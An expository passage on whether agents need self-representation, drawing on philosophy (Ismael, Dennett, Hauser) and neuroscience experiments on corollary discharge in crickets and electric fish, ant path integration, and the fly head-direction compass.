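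A clue on the way can produce the difference. Suppose the rat feels a draught on 80 per cent of its approaches to A and 20 per cent of its approaches to B. When it feels the draught, it can put the probability of A at 0.8. If it remembers for the last few steps whether it felt a draught, and turns right only if it didn't, it will choose correctly four times out of five. If an independent sound with the same odds also points to A, the probability rises to 0.64/(0.64 + 0.04), or about 0.94.

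If a rat always starts a maze from the same door, counting junctions works as well as knowing where it is. Knowing its location becomes worth the effort when the experimenter tosses a coin to choose the starting door.

Even so, the rat can reach the food without estimating its position. It could try left, come back if that fails, and try right. In a maze without loops, a rat that keeps its left whiskers against the wall will eventually reach the food from any starting point. The estimate saves walking, but the rat needs it only if it must get the first turn right.

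The rat's memory may also be no more than "turn left next". That instruction represents neither the rat nor the junction, and it concerns the rat only because the rat will carry it out. So an unpredictable start requires the rat to remember something, but not yet to represent where it is.

The case for representing the junction itself is stronger when the rat has more goals. If the rat also had to find water, salt and a nest, it would have to remember four correct turns at each junction, one for each goal. A state that meant "this is A" would serve for all four goals, and for any the rat discovered later.

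Some tasks don't require an agent to represent itself, because it can see everything that matters. Antikythera's *Other Minds* explains that in a game like Go, the best move depends only on the board and the rules, which both players know fully. AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the world's best Go players, could therefore carry out strategies lasting many turns without a self or a memory. It did have a built-in point of view, because its designers coded each stone as the player's or the opponent's rather than as black or white.

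### A ship that steers by a map

A rat with many goals would benefit from something like a chart. Ismael (2006), in *Saving the Baby*, describes how one works on a ship, counting the crew and instruments as parts of the ship:

1. The crew take sightings and read their instruments.
2. They turn the readings into coordinates and place a small model of the ship at that point on a map, facing the right way.
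3. An officer or a computer compares this position with the destination, weighs up the routes, and gives an order such as "head due north at 98 knots" (evidently a fast ship).
4. The crew carry out the order, the ship moves, and the cycle begins again.

Ismael uses "map" to mean any allocentric representation of the landscape. The sailors could be automata that obey orders without knowing where the ship is. The ship's position would then be represented only on the map, which could be stored in a computer where nobody ever looks at it.

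The model ship is a self-representation by Anderson and Perlis's definition, since it stands for the ship and orders based on it move the ship. It also does what the rat needed at the junctions. A lighthouse to port may require a turn on one voyage and no change of course on another, depending on where the ship is and where it is going. *Précis of The Situated Self* (Ismael, 2011) describes the agent's own situation as a "free parameter", meaning that it can vary while the model of the world stays the same.

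A map also combines information that arrived separately. Ismael compares this to a detective putting the bang one witness heard and the flash another saw on a single timeline. On the ship, a reef that a lookout reported last year and a depth reading from this morning can both affect the next order.

She contrasts the ship with two other designs. In a termite colony, information from each source feeds directly into its own motor system, and coordinated behaviour emerges from many parts working independently. The second design, which she attributes to the philosopher Daniel Dennett, has a map, a marker and a process of deliberation, like the ship, but these produce only talk, while separate subsystems do the steering.

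Secretly moving the model ship ten miles east would distinguish these designs. Ismael's ship would take a wrong course, while the ship built to Dennett's design would stay on course but report the wrong position. This test can't be done on a termite colony, because it has no model.

### Dennett's termites and Dennett's robot

Dennett and the psychologist Nicholas Humphrey hold that "there really is no proper-self". They argue that most systems that appear to have a central controller have none. A termite colony builds mounds, learns its territory and sends out raiding parties, all through individual termites acting without a master plan. A brain's many subsystems work the same way. We describe a person as having a self, and a colony as having aims, because it is a convenient way to predict the behaviour of the whole.

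In *The Self as a Center of Narrative Gravity*, Dennett compares the self to a centre of gravity, which helps us predict when a chair will tip over even though no part of the chair is its centre of gravity. He also imagines a robot that moves around the world while printing a novel about a character called Gilbert, whose adventures match the robot's own. The robot doesn't understand the novel, and there is no inner Gilbert writing it.

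According to *On Being Someone*, the most common reason for denying that there is a self is that nothing in the head could be what "I" refers to. But the model on a ship's map refers to the whole ship, even though the ship is not in the chart room. The lack of an inner self is therefore no evidence that people lack a self-representation that guides them. Ismael accepts that there is no inner self but objects to the further claim that the self-story has no effect.

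She argues that the machinery for producing a self-story takes a lot of resources, and that such machinery doesn't ordinarily evolve unless it improves behaviour. This argument is weaker than it looks, because the benefit might come from how other people respond to the story. When someone shuts Dennett's robot in a closet, it prints "Help me", and a passer-by may open the door. The story can get the robot out even though it has no influence on the robot's wheels. A self-story could therefore be worth having even if it does nothing within the agent.

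The ship shows only that a self-centred map can steer. Dennett himself doesn't always treat the story as having no effect on behaviour. Ismael quotes a passage from *Consciousness Explained* in which the machinery that composes the story also settles disputes between subsystems, and representing things to ourselves lets us work out policies well in advance. In 2011 she allowed that he may really be rejecting only the idea of an inner object that is in charge. She also grants that most behaviour doesn't involve the map, whose role she compares to that of a chief executive who sets long-term goals for a bureaucracy that largely runs itself. How much of human action depends on the map is still disputed, and is a question for experiments.

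### What a "you are here" marker saves

Ismael presents self-modelling as one strategy among several. Hauser (2021) builds on her account in *Why know myself?* and tries to prove the stronger claim that certain kinds of flexible behaviour are impossible without a self-model.

He calls behaviour flexible when it isn't simply a function of what the agent senses:

O = f(I, x₁, x₂, …)

Here O is the output, I is the sensory input, and each x is a further parameter inside the agent. Hauser's character Arsenius comes across a construction site on his way to work. When he leaves the house the next morning, he sees exactly what he saw the day before but takes a different route. The input is the same, so some x must have changed. In the maze, the rat's memory of the draught would be an x.

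The formula doesn't require any x to be about the agent, and Arsenius's new parameter is about a building site. Hauser bases his case for self-models on two more demanding situations, in which an agent has a very large number of parameters or has to respond to relations between objects. For him, a self-model is an objective model of the world plus a marker for the agent, like the blue dot in a phone's navigation app. The alternative is to store everything relative to the agent's own present state, as a desert ant does with the position of its nest.

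Storing its own position on a map leaves an agent with less to update when it moves. Suppose an agent keeps track of 200 landmarks by storing the vector from itself to each one. When it takes a step **s**, every vector **v** becomes **v** − **s**, which makes 200 updates. If it stores the landmarks on a map instead, only its own position **p** changes, to **p** + **s**. Over 1,000 steps, that is 1,000 updates instead of 200,000. A map also lets the agent correct many errors at once. If its estimate of its position has drifted by three metres and it then recognises one landmark, correcting **p** corrects its relation to all 200.

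Hauser says that the map keeps this advantage as long as the agent itself causes many of the changes. If the 200 landmarks were 200 other walkers, the map would need 201 updates at each step and the self-centred list only 200. A brain or network that adjusts all its vectors in parallel might also update 200 as quickly as one, although it would need more hardware. With a map, the agent must still subtract its own position from a landmark's to walk towards it, so an agent that consulted all 200 landmarks at every step would save little or nothing.

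A self-centred agent could instead leave the 200 vectors as they were when it set out, keep a running total of its steps, and subtract that total from a vector whenever it needs one. This takes one update per step, like the map. But the old vectors then form a map centred on the starting point, and the running total marks the agent's position on it.

The ant's estimate is a running total of this kind, with the nest as the starting point. When the ant uses only this total to get home, the total is a built-in point of view. If an ant combined it with stored vectors from the nest to other places, the same two numbers would give the ant's position on a map. So whether a state locates the agent can depend on what other information the agent combines it with.

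### Trees, ropes and the word "necessary"

Hauser's stronger claim is that an agent without a self-model cannot represent relations between objects even in principle, because it represents everything as a difference from its own state. To test this, suppose one tree is at (3, 4), meaning three metres to the agent's right and four metres ahead, and another is at (6, 8). The agent can subtract the first vector from the second to get (3, 4), so the trees are five metres apart. If the agent moves one metre right and two metres forward, the trees are at (2, 2) and (5, 6), and the difference is still (3, 4).

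This holds for any step **s**, because (**b** − **s**) − (**a** − **s**) = **b** − **a**. Turning round would change the two components but not the distance of five metres. An agent that stores only self-centred vectors can therefore use subtraction to work out whether a six-metre rope will reach from one tree to the other. The method also works for events. If one happened three hours ago and another five hours ago, they are two hours apart, and that interval stays the same as time passes.

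Hauser could reply that this agent calculates the relation but represents it *as* a relation only when it stores the result. A stored vector from tree to tree is no longer relative to the agent, so it is a fragment of an objective map. That is fair, but the fragment has no marker for the agent. The agent doesn't need one to work out whether the rope is long enough, because the answer doesn't depend on where the agent is. The reply therefore supports only the map half of the self-model, not the half that represents the agent.

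"Necessary" then has to mean something narrower. An agent that stores separate self-centred values and cannot combine them does need something more before it can respond to relations. That need is specific to this design, and adding subtraction removes it. Since finding the distance between two trees takes one subtraction in either format, the self-model's main advantage is still that it takes less work to keep up to date.

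If a tree is out of sight and an agent's only record of it is its place on an objective map, the agent must subtract its own position from the tree's to find the direction to the tree. It therefore needs a value for its own position.

### Planning for things that are not there

*Representation and Self-Awareness in Intentional Agents* (Brinck and Gärdenfors, 1999) distinguishes *cued* representations, which stand for something in the animal's current situation, from *detached* ones, which could be active even when the thing is absent. A cat waiting at a mouse-hole is using a cued representation, because the mouse is there although the cat can't see it. A chimpanzee that leaves a termite hill to find a twig and strip it into a fishing stick has a detached representation of a stick that does not yet exist.

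An animal with a coherent system of detached representations can try out actions in its head before risking them. But because this system is independent of the present situation, the animal can't learn from it how to begin. Brinck and Gärdenfors argue that a rat planning a route must represent its present location on its map, since otherwise it would not know where the route starts. They compare a rat that doesn't do this to someone who knows when Liz Taylor is due at the dentist, but not that she herself is Liz Taylor.

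On this account, the rat's achievement is modest. It needn't be able to imagine being somewhere else, or to wish it were at the T-junction next to the food.

The argument is sound for a rat whose map is like the ship's. But a rat might instead store links between views, such as "from this view, a left turn leads to that one", and plan from its current view. It would need a marker only if two places gave it the same view, as in the problem of the two junctions. Brinck and Gärdenfors take their evidence for maps from Edward Tolman's maze experiments of the 1930s, in which rats found the best paths. Hills and Butterfill (2015) acknowledge in *From foraging to autonoetic consciousness* that it is still highly debated which species, if any, have such maps.

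To plan for a team, an agent needs more than a marker for its present position. Brinck and Gärdenfors give the example of a footballer who works out the strategy for a match and has to treat himself the same way he treats the other players. Just as the radio forecast covers ten towns, a plan in which one player draws the defenders and another shoots covers several players, and each can follow it only if he knows which part is his.

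### Robots without a central map

Around 1990 the roboticist Rodney Brooks argued that a robot is often better off without an internal model, because the world is always up to date and the robot can consult it through its sensors. The early Roomba vacuum cleaners, made by a company Brooks had co-founded, took this approach and were a commercial success. They had no map and cleaned a room by crossing it many times, turning when they bumped into things. In 2015 the company released a Roomba that kept a map, so it could return to its charger in the middle of a job and then resume where it had stopped.

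Ismael accepts that direct links between sensors and motors can produce behaviour that resembles navigation. She thinks they fall short when an agent must respond differently to the same stimulus because its situation has changed. For example, an agent that resumes an interrupted cleaning job must treat the cleaned and uncleaned parts of the floor differently, even though they may look much the same.

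But a robot can locate itself without a central map. Maja Matarić, working in Brooks's laboratory, built a robot called Toto that followed walls and set up a small separate process for each landmark it met, such as a corridor running north. When Toto reached a landmark, that landmark's process became active and signalled the processes for neighbouring landmarks, making them easier to activate next. This helped Toto distinguish two corridors that looked the same, because usually only one of them adjoined the landmark it had just left. To send Toto somewhere, Matarić activated the destination's process, and a signal spread from there through the network until it reached the active process and set the robot's direction.

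Toto would fail the way Ismael's ship does when someone moves the model, even though Toto has no model ship and no officer to consult one. If the process for the wrong landmark became active, Toto would set off in the direction that was right from that landmark. Which process is active is therefore a self-locating state, although no separate part of Toto stands for Toto.

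## How do animals separate what they caused from what the world did?

Any agent that moves changes its own sensory input. When we shift our gaze, the image of the room slides across our retinas, yet the room seems to stay still. If the room moved instead, our receptors would respond in much the same way. Physiologists call input caused by an animal's own behaviour *reafference* and input caused by outside events *exafference*. As Fukutomi and Carlson (2020) explain in *A History of Corollary Discharge*, receptors can't distinguish the two, so the nervous system has to.

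The nervous system can tell which sensations the animal's own movements caused because it also produces the commands to move. It can send a copy of a command to its sensory areas, which can then account for the movement's effects. In 1950 Roger Sperry named this signal a *corollary discharge*, and Erich von Holst and Horst Mittelstaedt independently proposed an *efference copy*. The terms are often used interchangeably, but strictly a corollary discharge is any movement-related signal that influences sensory or motor processing, while an efference copy is a signal that subtracts the expected input.

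### The fly with its head upside down

Suppose a fly turns left at 30 degrees per second while the scene around it drifts right at 5 degrees per second. Subtraction would work like this:

1. The motor centre issues the command to turn left at 30 degrees per second.
2. A copy of the command goes to the visual system.
3. The visual system converts the copy into a prediction that the image will move right at 30 degrees per second.
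4. The image actually moves right at 35 degrees per second.
5. Subtracting the prediction leaves 5 degrees per second, which is the movement of the world.

The fly needs a correction like this because it has an *optokinetic reflex*. When the scene moves right, the fly turns right to keep the image steady. A voluntary left turn also makes the image move right, so an uncorrected reflex would oppose every turn. In normal flies, this doesn't happen. Their brains might subtract the expected motion or switch the reflex off during voluntary turns.

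Von Holst and Mittelstaedt distinguished between these possibilities by rotating a fly's head 180 degrees about its long axis, which reversed the horizontal motion of the image. Once the fly began to turn in either direction, it kept circling. If voluntary turning switched the reflex off, the reversal should not have had this effect.

Subtracting the predicted image motion from the motion the fly sees explains why. A fly turning left at 30 degrees per second in a stationary room still predicts that the image will move right at that speed (+30). With its head rotated, it sees the image move left instead (−30). The difference is −30 − 30 = −60, so the fly reacts as if the room were moving left at 60 degrees per second. It turns further left to follow, which makes the image move left even faster.

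The circling alone doesn't prove that there is a copy. A fly with an uncorrected reflex would also circle, because the reversed image would make the reflex reinforce each turn instead of opposing it. The normal fly's ability to turn freely is the evidence against an uncorrected reflex. The argument for subtraction therefore depends on comparing both flies' behaviour, since nobody recorded the copy itself.

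Sperry got similar circling from a swellfish by rotating one of its eyes and covering the other with foil. He then removed the balance organs and various parts of the brain. The circling stopped only when he removed the part of the optic tectum, a visual area of the midbrain, that received input from the rotated eye. Sperry concluded that the copy and the visual signal probably meet there. But that part received the reversed image, so removing it might have stopped the circling even if the two signals meet elsewhere.

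### The cricket that sings in silence

Behavioural experiments like these don't show where the correcting signal comes from. Muscles and joints also send signals when an animal moves, and the brain might use those instead of a copy of the motor command, known as a corollary discharge. In crayfish, some visual neurons stopped responding when the animal moved its eyes, but they also stopped when an experimenter moved the eyes. There was no command in the second case, so sensory feedback must have been responsible. To isolate a corollary discharge, researchers have to prevent the movement while the command continues.

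James Poulet and Berthold Hedwig studied this in singing crickets. A male cricket sings by rubbing its forewings together, producing over 100 decibels close to its own ears, which are on its front legs. In *A corollary discharge maintains auditory sensitivity during sound production*, they write that any animal that calls has to distinguish its own sounds from others and keep its hearing from becoming desensitised.

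Crickets rarely sing with electrodes in them, so the experimenters injected drugs into the brain to trigger the song. They recorded from inside single auditory neurons under three conditions.

- *Normal song.* The neurons fired in response to the cricket's own chirps, but less than they did to 100-decibel sounds when the cricket was at rest.
- *Silent song.* With one forewing removed, the cricket went through the motions of singing without making a sound. The neurons still received inhibition in time with the wing movements.
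- *Song without movement.* The experimenters cut the motor and sensory nerves, sparing only those from the ears. The stump of the wing nerve still carried the rhythm of the song, and the inhibition still kept time with it.

In the last condition the cricket neither moved nor made a sound, so the inhibition had to come from within its nervous system. In *The cellular basis of a corollary discharge*, Poulet and Hedwig later traced it to a single neuron. The neuron runs the length of the cricket's nervous system, according to the University of Cambridge's *Corollary discharge mechanism during singing*, and the circuit that generates the song drives it. Activating this neuron made the auditory neurons respond less, and inactivating it during song removed the inhibition. The neuron takes no part in producing the song, so these changes can't be a side effect of altering the song.

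This is unusually good evidence of a functional role. The cricket needs only a signal that reduces the response at the right moments, not a prediction of what its song will sound like. *Local prothoracic auditory neurons in Ensifera*, a review of hearing in crickets and their relatives, explains that this reduction keeps the cricket sensitive to outside sounds that follow its own. But the evidence doesn't show that the cricket recognises its song as its own, because the inhibition would protect its hearing whether or not it did.

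Crickets also have wind-sensitive hairs at the rear, which detect the rush of air from an approaching predator. Schöneich and Hedwig (2015), in *Corollary discharge inhibition of wind-sensitive cercal giant interneurons*, found that singing inhibits this pathway too, but as the wings open, not as they close and make the sound. Activating the neuron that inhibits hearing during song had no effect on the wind-sensitive neuron they recorded from. They concluded that a separate corollary discharge must be responsible, so at least these two kinds of inhibition don't come from one general signal that the cricket is singing.

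### The electric fish's negative image

African mormyrid fish produce brief electric pulses from an organ near the tail. They use three kinds of receptor to detect other fish's pulses, distortions that nearby objects cause in their own pulses, and the weak, slow electric fields of prey such as worms. Fukutomi and Carlson describe how the three sensory pathways use corollary discharges differently.

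For communication, the fish's own pulse is noise, so the brain blocks the response to any pulse that arrives shortly after its own command. To sense objects, the fish needs the echo-like changes in its own pulse, so the brain boosts input that arrives 6 to 11 milliseconds after the command. Hunting is harder because the fish's own pulse disturbs the prey receptors for about 100 milliseconds, in a complicated pattern, and blocking everything during that time would hide the prey as well.

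Curtis Bell found that the brain learns to subtract the disturbance. In a four-stage experiment, he paralysed a fish with curare. This silenced its electric organ, but its brain kept sending the organ commands. An electrode beside the tail detected each command, and another recorded neurons in the brain area that first receives the prey signals.

1. At first the command alone had no effect on a neuron's firing.
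2. Bell then delivered an artificial electric pulse with each command. The neuron responded with a pause followed by a burst.
3. After several minutes of pairing, most of this response had disappeared.
4. Bell switched the artificial pulse off. The command alone now changed the neuron's firing, in a pattern that resembled the original response turned upside down.

This inverted pattern is called the *negative image*. It adds to the response that the pulse produces, cancelling the expected part and leaving the response to anything else. The negative image faded as the commands continued without the pulse.

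Later experiments identified the learning rule. Nerve fibres carry the corollary discharge to cells that also receive the electrical input. The fibres fire at different delays after the command, so together they span the disturbance's full duration. A fibre's connection to a cell weakens if its signal arrives just before the cell fires a particular kind of spike, and strengthens if the signal arrives after the spike. The rule is called *anti-Hebbian* because Hebbian learning strengthens inputs that help a cell fire.

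A simplified calculation shows how this produces a negative image. Suppose that 40 milliseconds after the command, the pulse makes a cell fire 10 extra spikes per second. The fibres active just before then lose strength, and each pairing removes a tenth of the remaining excess. After *n* pairings the excess is 10 × 0.9ⁿ, which is 9 after one pairing and about 1.2 after twenty. If the pulse now stops, the weakened fibres leave the cell firing about 8.8 spikes per second below its normal rate. Where the pulse had reduced firing, the connections strengthen instead, and the cell fires above its normal rate when the pulse stops.

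This rule cancels input that reliably follows a command, whether or not the fish caused it. Bell's stimulator produced the pulse, and the brain still cancelled it. The brain should also cancel a neighbour's pulse if it happened to arrive at the same delay every time. In the communication pathway a single coincidence is enough, since artificial pulses delivered just after a command produced no response in the midbrain. These circuits separate input that follows a command from input that doesn't, which in ordinary life usually matches the difference between what the animal caused and what the world did.

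The fish's communication receptors pick up both its own pulses and its neighbours'. It can block its own pulses by their timing and treat the rest as its neighbours', so, unlike the rescue robots, it doesn't need labels.

### Learning a song and aiming the eyes

Crapse and Sommer's *Corollary discharge across the animal kingdom* describes the mechanism as remarkably uniform across species. The mechanism can do more than cancel unwanted input.

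Monkeys use information about their own eye-movement commands to direct their eyes. In the double-step task, two lights flash and go out before the monkey's eyes move, and the monkey must look at where each one was. After the first eye movement, the second light's original position on the retina no longer gives the right direction, so the brain must allow for that movement. Fukutomi and Carlson report that Sommer and Wurtz made monkeys worse at this task by inactivating a pathway that carries information about eye-movement commands to the frontal cortex. Desert ants update the direction of their nest in a similar way.

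Young songbirds may use a corollary discharge, a copy of the song command, to learn to sing. They have to match their own song to one they remember from a tutor, and in one theory the copy helps them compare the two. When researchers destroyed neurons that carried song-related motor signals to an auditory area in juvenile birds, the birds learned less well. This suggests that the signal helps them learn, although researchers still disagree about what it contributes.

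### Must a predicting brain model itself?

Each of these circuits compensates for particular effects of particular movements. Hohwy and Michael argue in *Why should any body have a self?* that to predict its input successfully, a brain must also model the agent as one of the causes of that input.

One argument starts from *predictive processing*, a theory that the brain works out what is causing its sensory input by predicting that input and reducing the errors. It can reduce them by revising its model or by acting to make the input match the prediction. Suppose the brain has worked out where a light is, but the light keeps disappearing. The brain could explain this by adding another cause to its model, such as a hand passing in front of the light. But if the perceiver is blinking, the model has to include the perceiver's own eyelids. The same reasoning applies to the rest of the body. For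 example, a chair may creak because the person sitting in it has gained weight.

Hohwy and Michael then extend the argument to the causes of what the body does. A puff of air can make someone blink, and so can a fright, so a brain that predicts blinks well has to take fear into account. Someone who keeps leaving parties early may find that the best explanation is that he is becoming introverted. Traits and lasting desires explain many separate actions, much as the season explains many separate rainy days. Hohwy and Michael take the self to be this network of causes inside the agent, and the self-model to be the brain's representation of it. They think an agent needs the model because it acts, since without action no changes in its input would call for such an explanation.

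If they are right, self-models should be common. Wotton (2024) argues in *The Philosopher and the Beetle* that a widely held version of predictive processing implies something even stronger, that any predictive agent capable of attention can explicitly represent itself as an agent. In this version, attention means giving more weight to prediction errors that are likely to be reliable.

Following John Perry, Wotton holds that an agent has a basic self-representation if it gains information in ways that normally inform it only about itself, and uses that information in actions that normally affect only itself. An animal that scratches an itch does both. Such an agent can make errors about itself, such as where a limb is. If it can attend, it must sometimes give those errors extra weight. Wotton argues that an agent explicitly represents whatever it attends to in this way, so a beetle could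 represent itself explicitly.

Wotton doesn't simply accept this conclusion. One could give up the intuition that self-awareness is rare, the theory of attention, or Perry's account. Wotton suggests a fourth option, that only some brains use predictive processing.

### Whose eyelids?

To discount a blink, a brain needs a signal that the eyelids are closing and a prediction of how dark it will get. It doesn't need to represent whose eyelids they are, because its commands reach only one pair. Hohwy and Michael themselves write that the perceiver models "part of what happens to be their own body". A person can know about someone without realizing that it is himself, as Oedipus did. The blink argument shows that the brain may need to model the agent's body, but not that it must represent this body *as* the agent's own.

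Venter (2018) makes a related criticism in *Representing the Self in Predictive Processing*, starting from the guarantee against misidentification that proprioception provides. Venter concludes that the self enters perception through how information arrives as well as what it represents, and counts both as ways of representing the self. Musholt's objection to Bermúdez applies here too, since a channel with this guarantee doesn't have to identify anyone. The cricket's corollary discharge is such a channel because it can come only from the cricket's own song circuit.

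Wotton's argument has this problem too. A beetle that attends to an unexpected signal from its leg may explicitly represent the leg's position without representing whose leg it is. Wotton counts this as self-representation because of where the information comes from and what it is used for. By that standard, the desert ant's representation of its distance and bearing to its nest would probably count too. That standard makes the claim that self-awareness is common plausible, but much less surprising than it sounds.

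Hohwy and Michael could reply that any brain whose predictions depend so closely on the agent's movements must contain a model of the agent. But in *Modelling ourselves*, Pezzulo and Sims (2021) distinguish *having* a model from *being* one. Some robots can walk without a controller because their bodies are so well suited to gravity. Under this distinction, such a robot can be a model of an aspect of its surroundings without having a separate model inside it. Pezzulo and Sims think that whether the theory behind predictive processing implies internal representations depends on what "representation" means.

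Experiments on crickets and fish can test the particular accounts of brains and bodies that researchers build on the general theory, but they can't settle the theory itself. In *The self-evidencing agent*, Hohwy treats the theory's basic principle as *a priori*, which means that observations can't confirm it.

Hohwy and Michael's case is strongest for causes that have many effects. Fear changes how an animal blinks, breathes and runs. A brain that represented the fear could predict all of these changes together, instead of learning about each one separately. Such a state would be closer to a self-model because it would help predict so much of what the animal does. The fly, cricket and fish experiments don't test for a state like this, and the cricket's separate pathways for sound and wind show that an animal can distinguish some effects of its own actions from outside events without one.

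The fish comes closest to having a self-model, because its negative image makes predictions and changes with experience. But the image predicts only how one command affects one kind of input. It doesn't represent the fish's body in a way that could also predict the effects of swimming or turning. These experiments therefore show only that the animals use a built-in point of view, the lowest rung of the ladder. A corollary discharge could support a higher rung if an animal used it to work out which of several moving things it controlled, because the animal would then have to pick out one of them.

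## Do signals of place and heading steer animals to their goals?

A corollary discharge accounts for the effects of one movement at a time, while path integration adds many movements together. Desert ants of the genus *Cataglyphis* depend on path integration to get home. They search the salt pans of North Africa for insects killed by the heat, then run straight back over ground that may have no landmarks. *Path integration in a three-dimensional world* reports foraging trips of up to 1,200 metres.

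### An ant's running total

Suppose an ant leaves its nest and walks 10 metres north, 6 metres east and 2 metres south. If we write each stretch as (metres east, metres north), its running total grows as follows:

1. The first stretch gives (0, 10).
2. The second adds (6, 0), which makes (6, 10).
3. The third adds (0, −2), which makes (6, 8).

The way home is the reverse of the total, (−6, −8). Its length is √(36 + 64) = 10 metres, compared with the 18 metres the ant has walked, and it points about 37 degrees west of due south. The ant judges direction mainly from the sun and the pattern of polarised light in the sky.

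Müller and Wehner (1988), in *Path integration in desert ants, Cataglyphis fortis*, controlled the outbound routes of ants and concluded that the ants only approximate this sum, using a simpler method that produces small but systematic errors. The errors are evidence that ants navigate this way, because an ant that found its nest by sight or smell would not be expected to make them.

Carrying an ant somewhere else doesn't change its running total of the distance and direction it has walked, so displaced ants walk the wrong way. When researchers moved ants from a feeder at the end of a 15-metre channel to a separate test ground, the ants set off parallel to the channel. *Cataglyphis fortis* ants run about the full distance home and then search in loops around the spot where the nest should be. *Uncertainty about nest position influences systematic search strategies in desert ants* links the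 pattern of this search to the ant's uncertainty, which grows with the length of the trip.

Two ants at the same spot can also head in opposite directions because their totals differ. Researchers caught ants at a feeder and released some at the nest entrance. These ants ran past the entrance, continuing in the direction from feeder to nest. Others had to go inside the nest first, and they set off for the feeder when they came out. Going inside evidently resets the total to zero.

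Andel and Wehner (2004), in *Path integration in desert ants, Cataglyphis*, used this to make homing ants run away from home. They had ants repeatedly walk a familiar route from the feeder to the nest, carrying them back to the start each time. If the nest is 10 metres south of the feeder, the first run brings the total to zero. After a second run, the total corresponds to a position 10 metres south of the nest, so an ant following it would head north. On unfamiliar ground, the ants ran in the wrong direction. An ant that had stored the nest's direction from the feeder would not have done this.

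### Ants on stilts

To keep a total, an ant also has to measure how far it walks. In *The Ant Odometer*, Wittlinger, Wehner and Wolf (2006) tested whether ants use their strides to do this. They trained ants to walk 10 metres along a channel from nest to feeder. At the feeder, they caught the ants and either lengthened their legs with stilts of pig bristle or shortened them by cutting off the lower part. The ants then walked home along a longer channel, and the experimenters recorded where they turned back and began searching to and fro for the nest.

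| Legs | Where ants searched, if altered at the feeder | Where they searched after walking out on the altered legs |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 10.20 m | – |
| On stilts | 15.30 m | 10.55 m |
| Shortened | 5.75 m | 10.25 m |

Ants on stilts walked one and a half times as far as they should have, and ants with shortened legs stopped a little over halfway. The experimenters then put the ants back in their nest and waited for them to return to the feeder. This time the ants had walked out and back with strides of the same length, and they searched in nearly the right place, so the altered legs had not simply confused them.

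From high-speed film of other ants, the researchers calculated that the shortest legs should reduce the distance walked by about 28 per cent, but the ants fell about 44 per cent short. The researchers judged the overall agreement good, though something besides stride length may also have shortened the walk. According to *Two distance memories in desert ants*, ants also measure distance by the movement of the ground across their field of view.

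An ant doesn't always act on its total. Researchers caught foragers of the Australian ant *Myrmecia croslandi* at the trees where they feed and released them 10 to 15 metres from the nest, on different sides of it. The ants went straight home from every side, even though their totals pointed elsewhere. When released 100 metres away, where there were few landmarks, ants of this species did follow their totals. They seem to rely on familiar views instead when those are available. An experimenter who tested these ants only near the nest might have concluded that they don't use the total.

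### The fly's compass

In the ant experiments, researchers alter the measurements that go into the signal or move the ant so that its total is wrong. In fruit flies, they can alter the signal itself.

In 2015 Johannes Seelig and Vivek Jayaraman held flies' heads still under a microscope while the flies walked on a floating ball. When a fly turned the ball, the visual scene around the fly turned too. The researchers saw a single patch of active neurons in a ring-shaped structure in the middle of the brain, and the patch moved round the ring as the fly turned. The patch also followed the fly's turns in darkness, though it gradually drifted from the true heading. When the fly stood still, the patch stayed in place.

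The ring holds a heading because active neurons help to keep their neighbours active, while inhibition quietens the rest. Activity can therefore settle anywhere on the ring, but in only one place at a time. Two other groups of neurons move it, one firing more during left turns and the other during right turns. Each group excites ring neurons a step further round in its own direction. If we divide the ring into 16 sections, each covers 22.5 degrees, so a 90-degree turn moves the activity by four sections. When the fly can see landmarks, they correct any drift in the heading.

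No point on the ring stands for north. When two flies face the same landmark, one fly's patch may be at the top of the ring and the other's at the bottom. The patch's position indicates a fly's heading only relative to where the patch was when that fly last faced a given direction.

In 2017, Sung Soo Kim and colleagues moved the patch by using light to activate neurons at another point on the ring. The old patch vanished, and the new one remained after the light went off. This supported the account of how the ring holds a heading, but a fly could have such a ring without using it to steer.

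In 2018, Ysabel Giraldo and colleagues showed that flies do need these compass neurons for some kinds of steering. Flies can fly straight by keeping a bright spot, which stands in for the sun, at a fixed angle such as 70 degrees to the left. When the researchers silenced the neurons, the flies could no longer hold such an angle and headed towards the spot instead. Flies evidently don't need the compass to approach something they can see. However, silencing the neurons may disrupt more than the heading signal.

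Jonathan Green, Gaby Maimon and colleagues got round this problem in 2019 by making the signal false. Their flies walked on a ball and kept to a chosen angle relative to a bright bar, often for hundreds of body lengths. The experimenters had made certain neurons in the circuit sensitive to a chemical, and they released a little of it to rotate the patch briefly. The scene had not moved and the fly was still facing the way it had chosen, yet it slowed down and turned off course, in the direction that would bring the patch back to its old position.

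### From a heading to a turn

To steer, a fly must keep some record of the direction it wants to go and compare it with its current heading. In 2024 two groups, one led by Maimon and the other by Rachel Wilson, described circuits that do this.

Maimon's group found neurons whose activity matched the fly's goal direction, even when the fly was temporarily facing another way. When the group used light to activate a chosen subset of these neurons, flies turned to walk in the corresponding direction. Both groups also studied PFL3 neurons, which receive the heading and goal signals. Those on one side of the brain drive left turns and those on the other drive right turns. The two sets receive copies of the heading signal shifted by roughly 60 degrees in opposite directions, and each set responds most when its shifted heading matches the goal.

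A simplified calculation shows why the shifts matter. Let *e* be the angle by which the fly faces to the right of its goal. Suppose the left-turn cells respond in proportion to cos(*e* − 60°) and the right-turn cells to cos(*e* + 60°).

- If *e* = 0°, both responses are 0.5 and the fly goes straight.
- If *e* = 30°, the left-turn cells give 0.87 and the right-turn cells give 0, so the fly turns left.
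- If *e* = −30°, the values are reversed and the fly turns right.

The difference between the two is 2 sin 60° sin *e*, or about 1.73 sin *e*. The difference is also zero when the fly faces directly away from its goal, which would leave it walking the wrong way. Wilson's group found that related cells, called PFL2, become active when the fly is far off course and make it turn harder.

When Maimon's group blocked the output of some PFL3 neurons, flies were worse at holding arbitrary directions. These experiments altered the heading, the goal and the cells that compare them, and each change affected the fly's steering as the account predicts. No other self-locating signal in this section has been tested this way so many times. However, most of these flies were tethered, and the circuit tracks only which way they face, not where they are.

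The ring is on the second rung of the ladder because it represents the fly's heading in coordinates that don't turn with the fly. It has no element that stands for the fly, because it only ever receives that fly's heading.

### Place cells

Rats and mice have brain cells that signal position as well as heading. In 1971 John O'Keefe and Jonathan Dostrovsky reported *place cells* in the hippocampus, a region deep in the brain. Each place cell fires when the animal is in a particular place. Nearby regions contain head-direction cells, which fire when the animal faces a certain way, and grid cells, which fire at regularly spaced points across the floor.

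O'Keefe (1994), in *Cognitive Maps, Time and Causality*, proposed that signals of place, direction and distance make up a *cognitive map*, which an animal can use to plan a course to a remembered place. Part of the evidence comes from the Morris water maze, a round tub of cloudy water with a transparent platform just below the surface. At first, a rat swims around the edge and in circles, but after about eight trials it can swim almost straight to the platform from any starting point.

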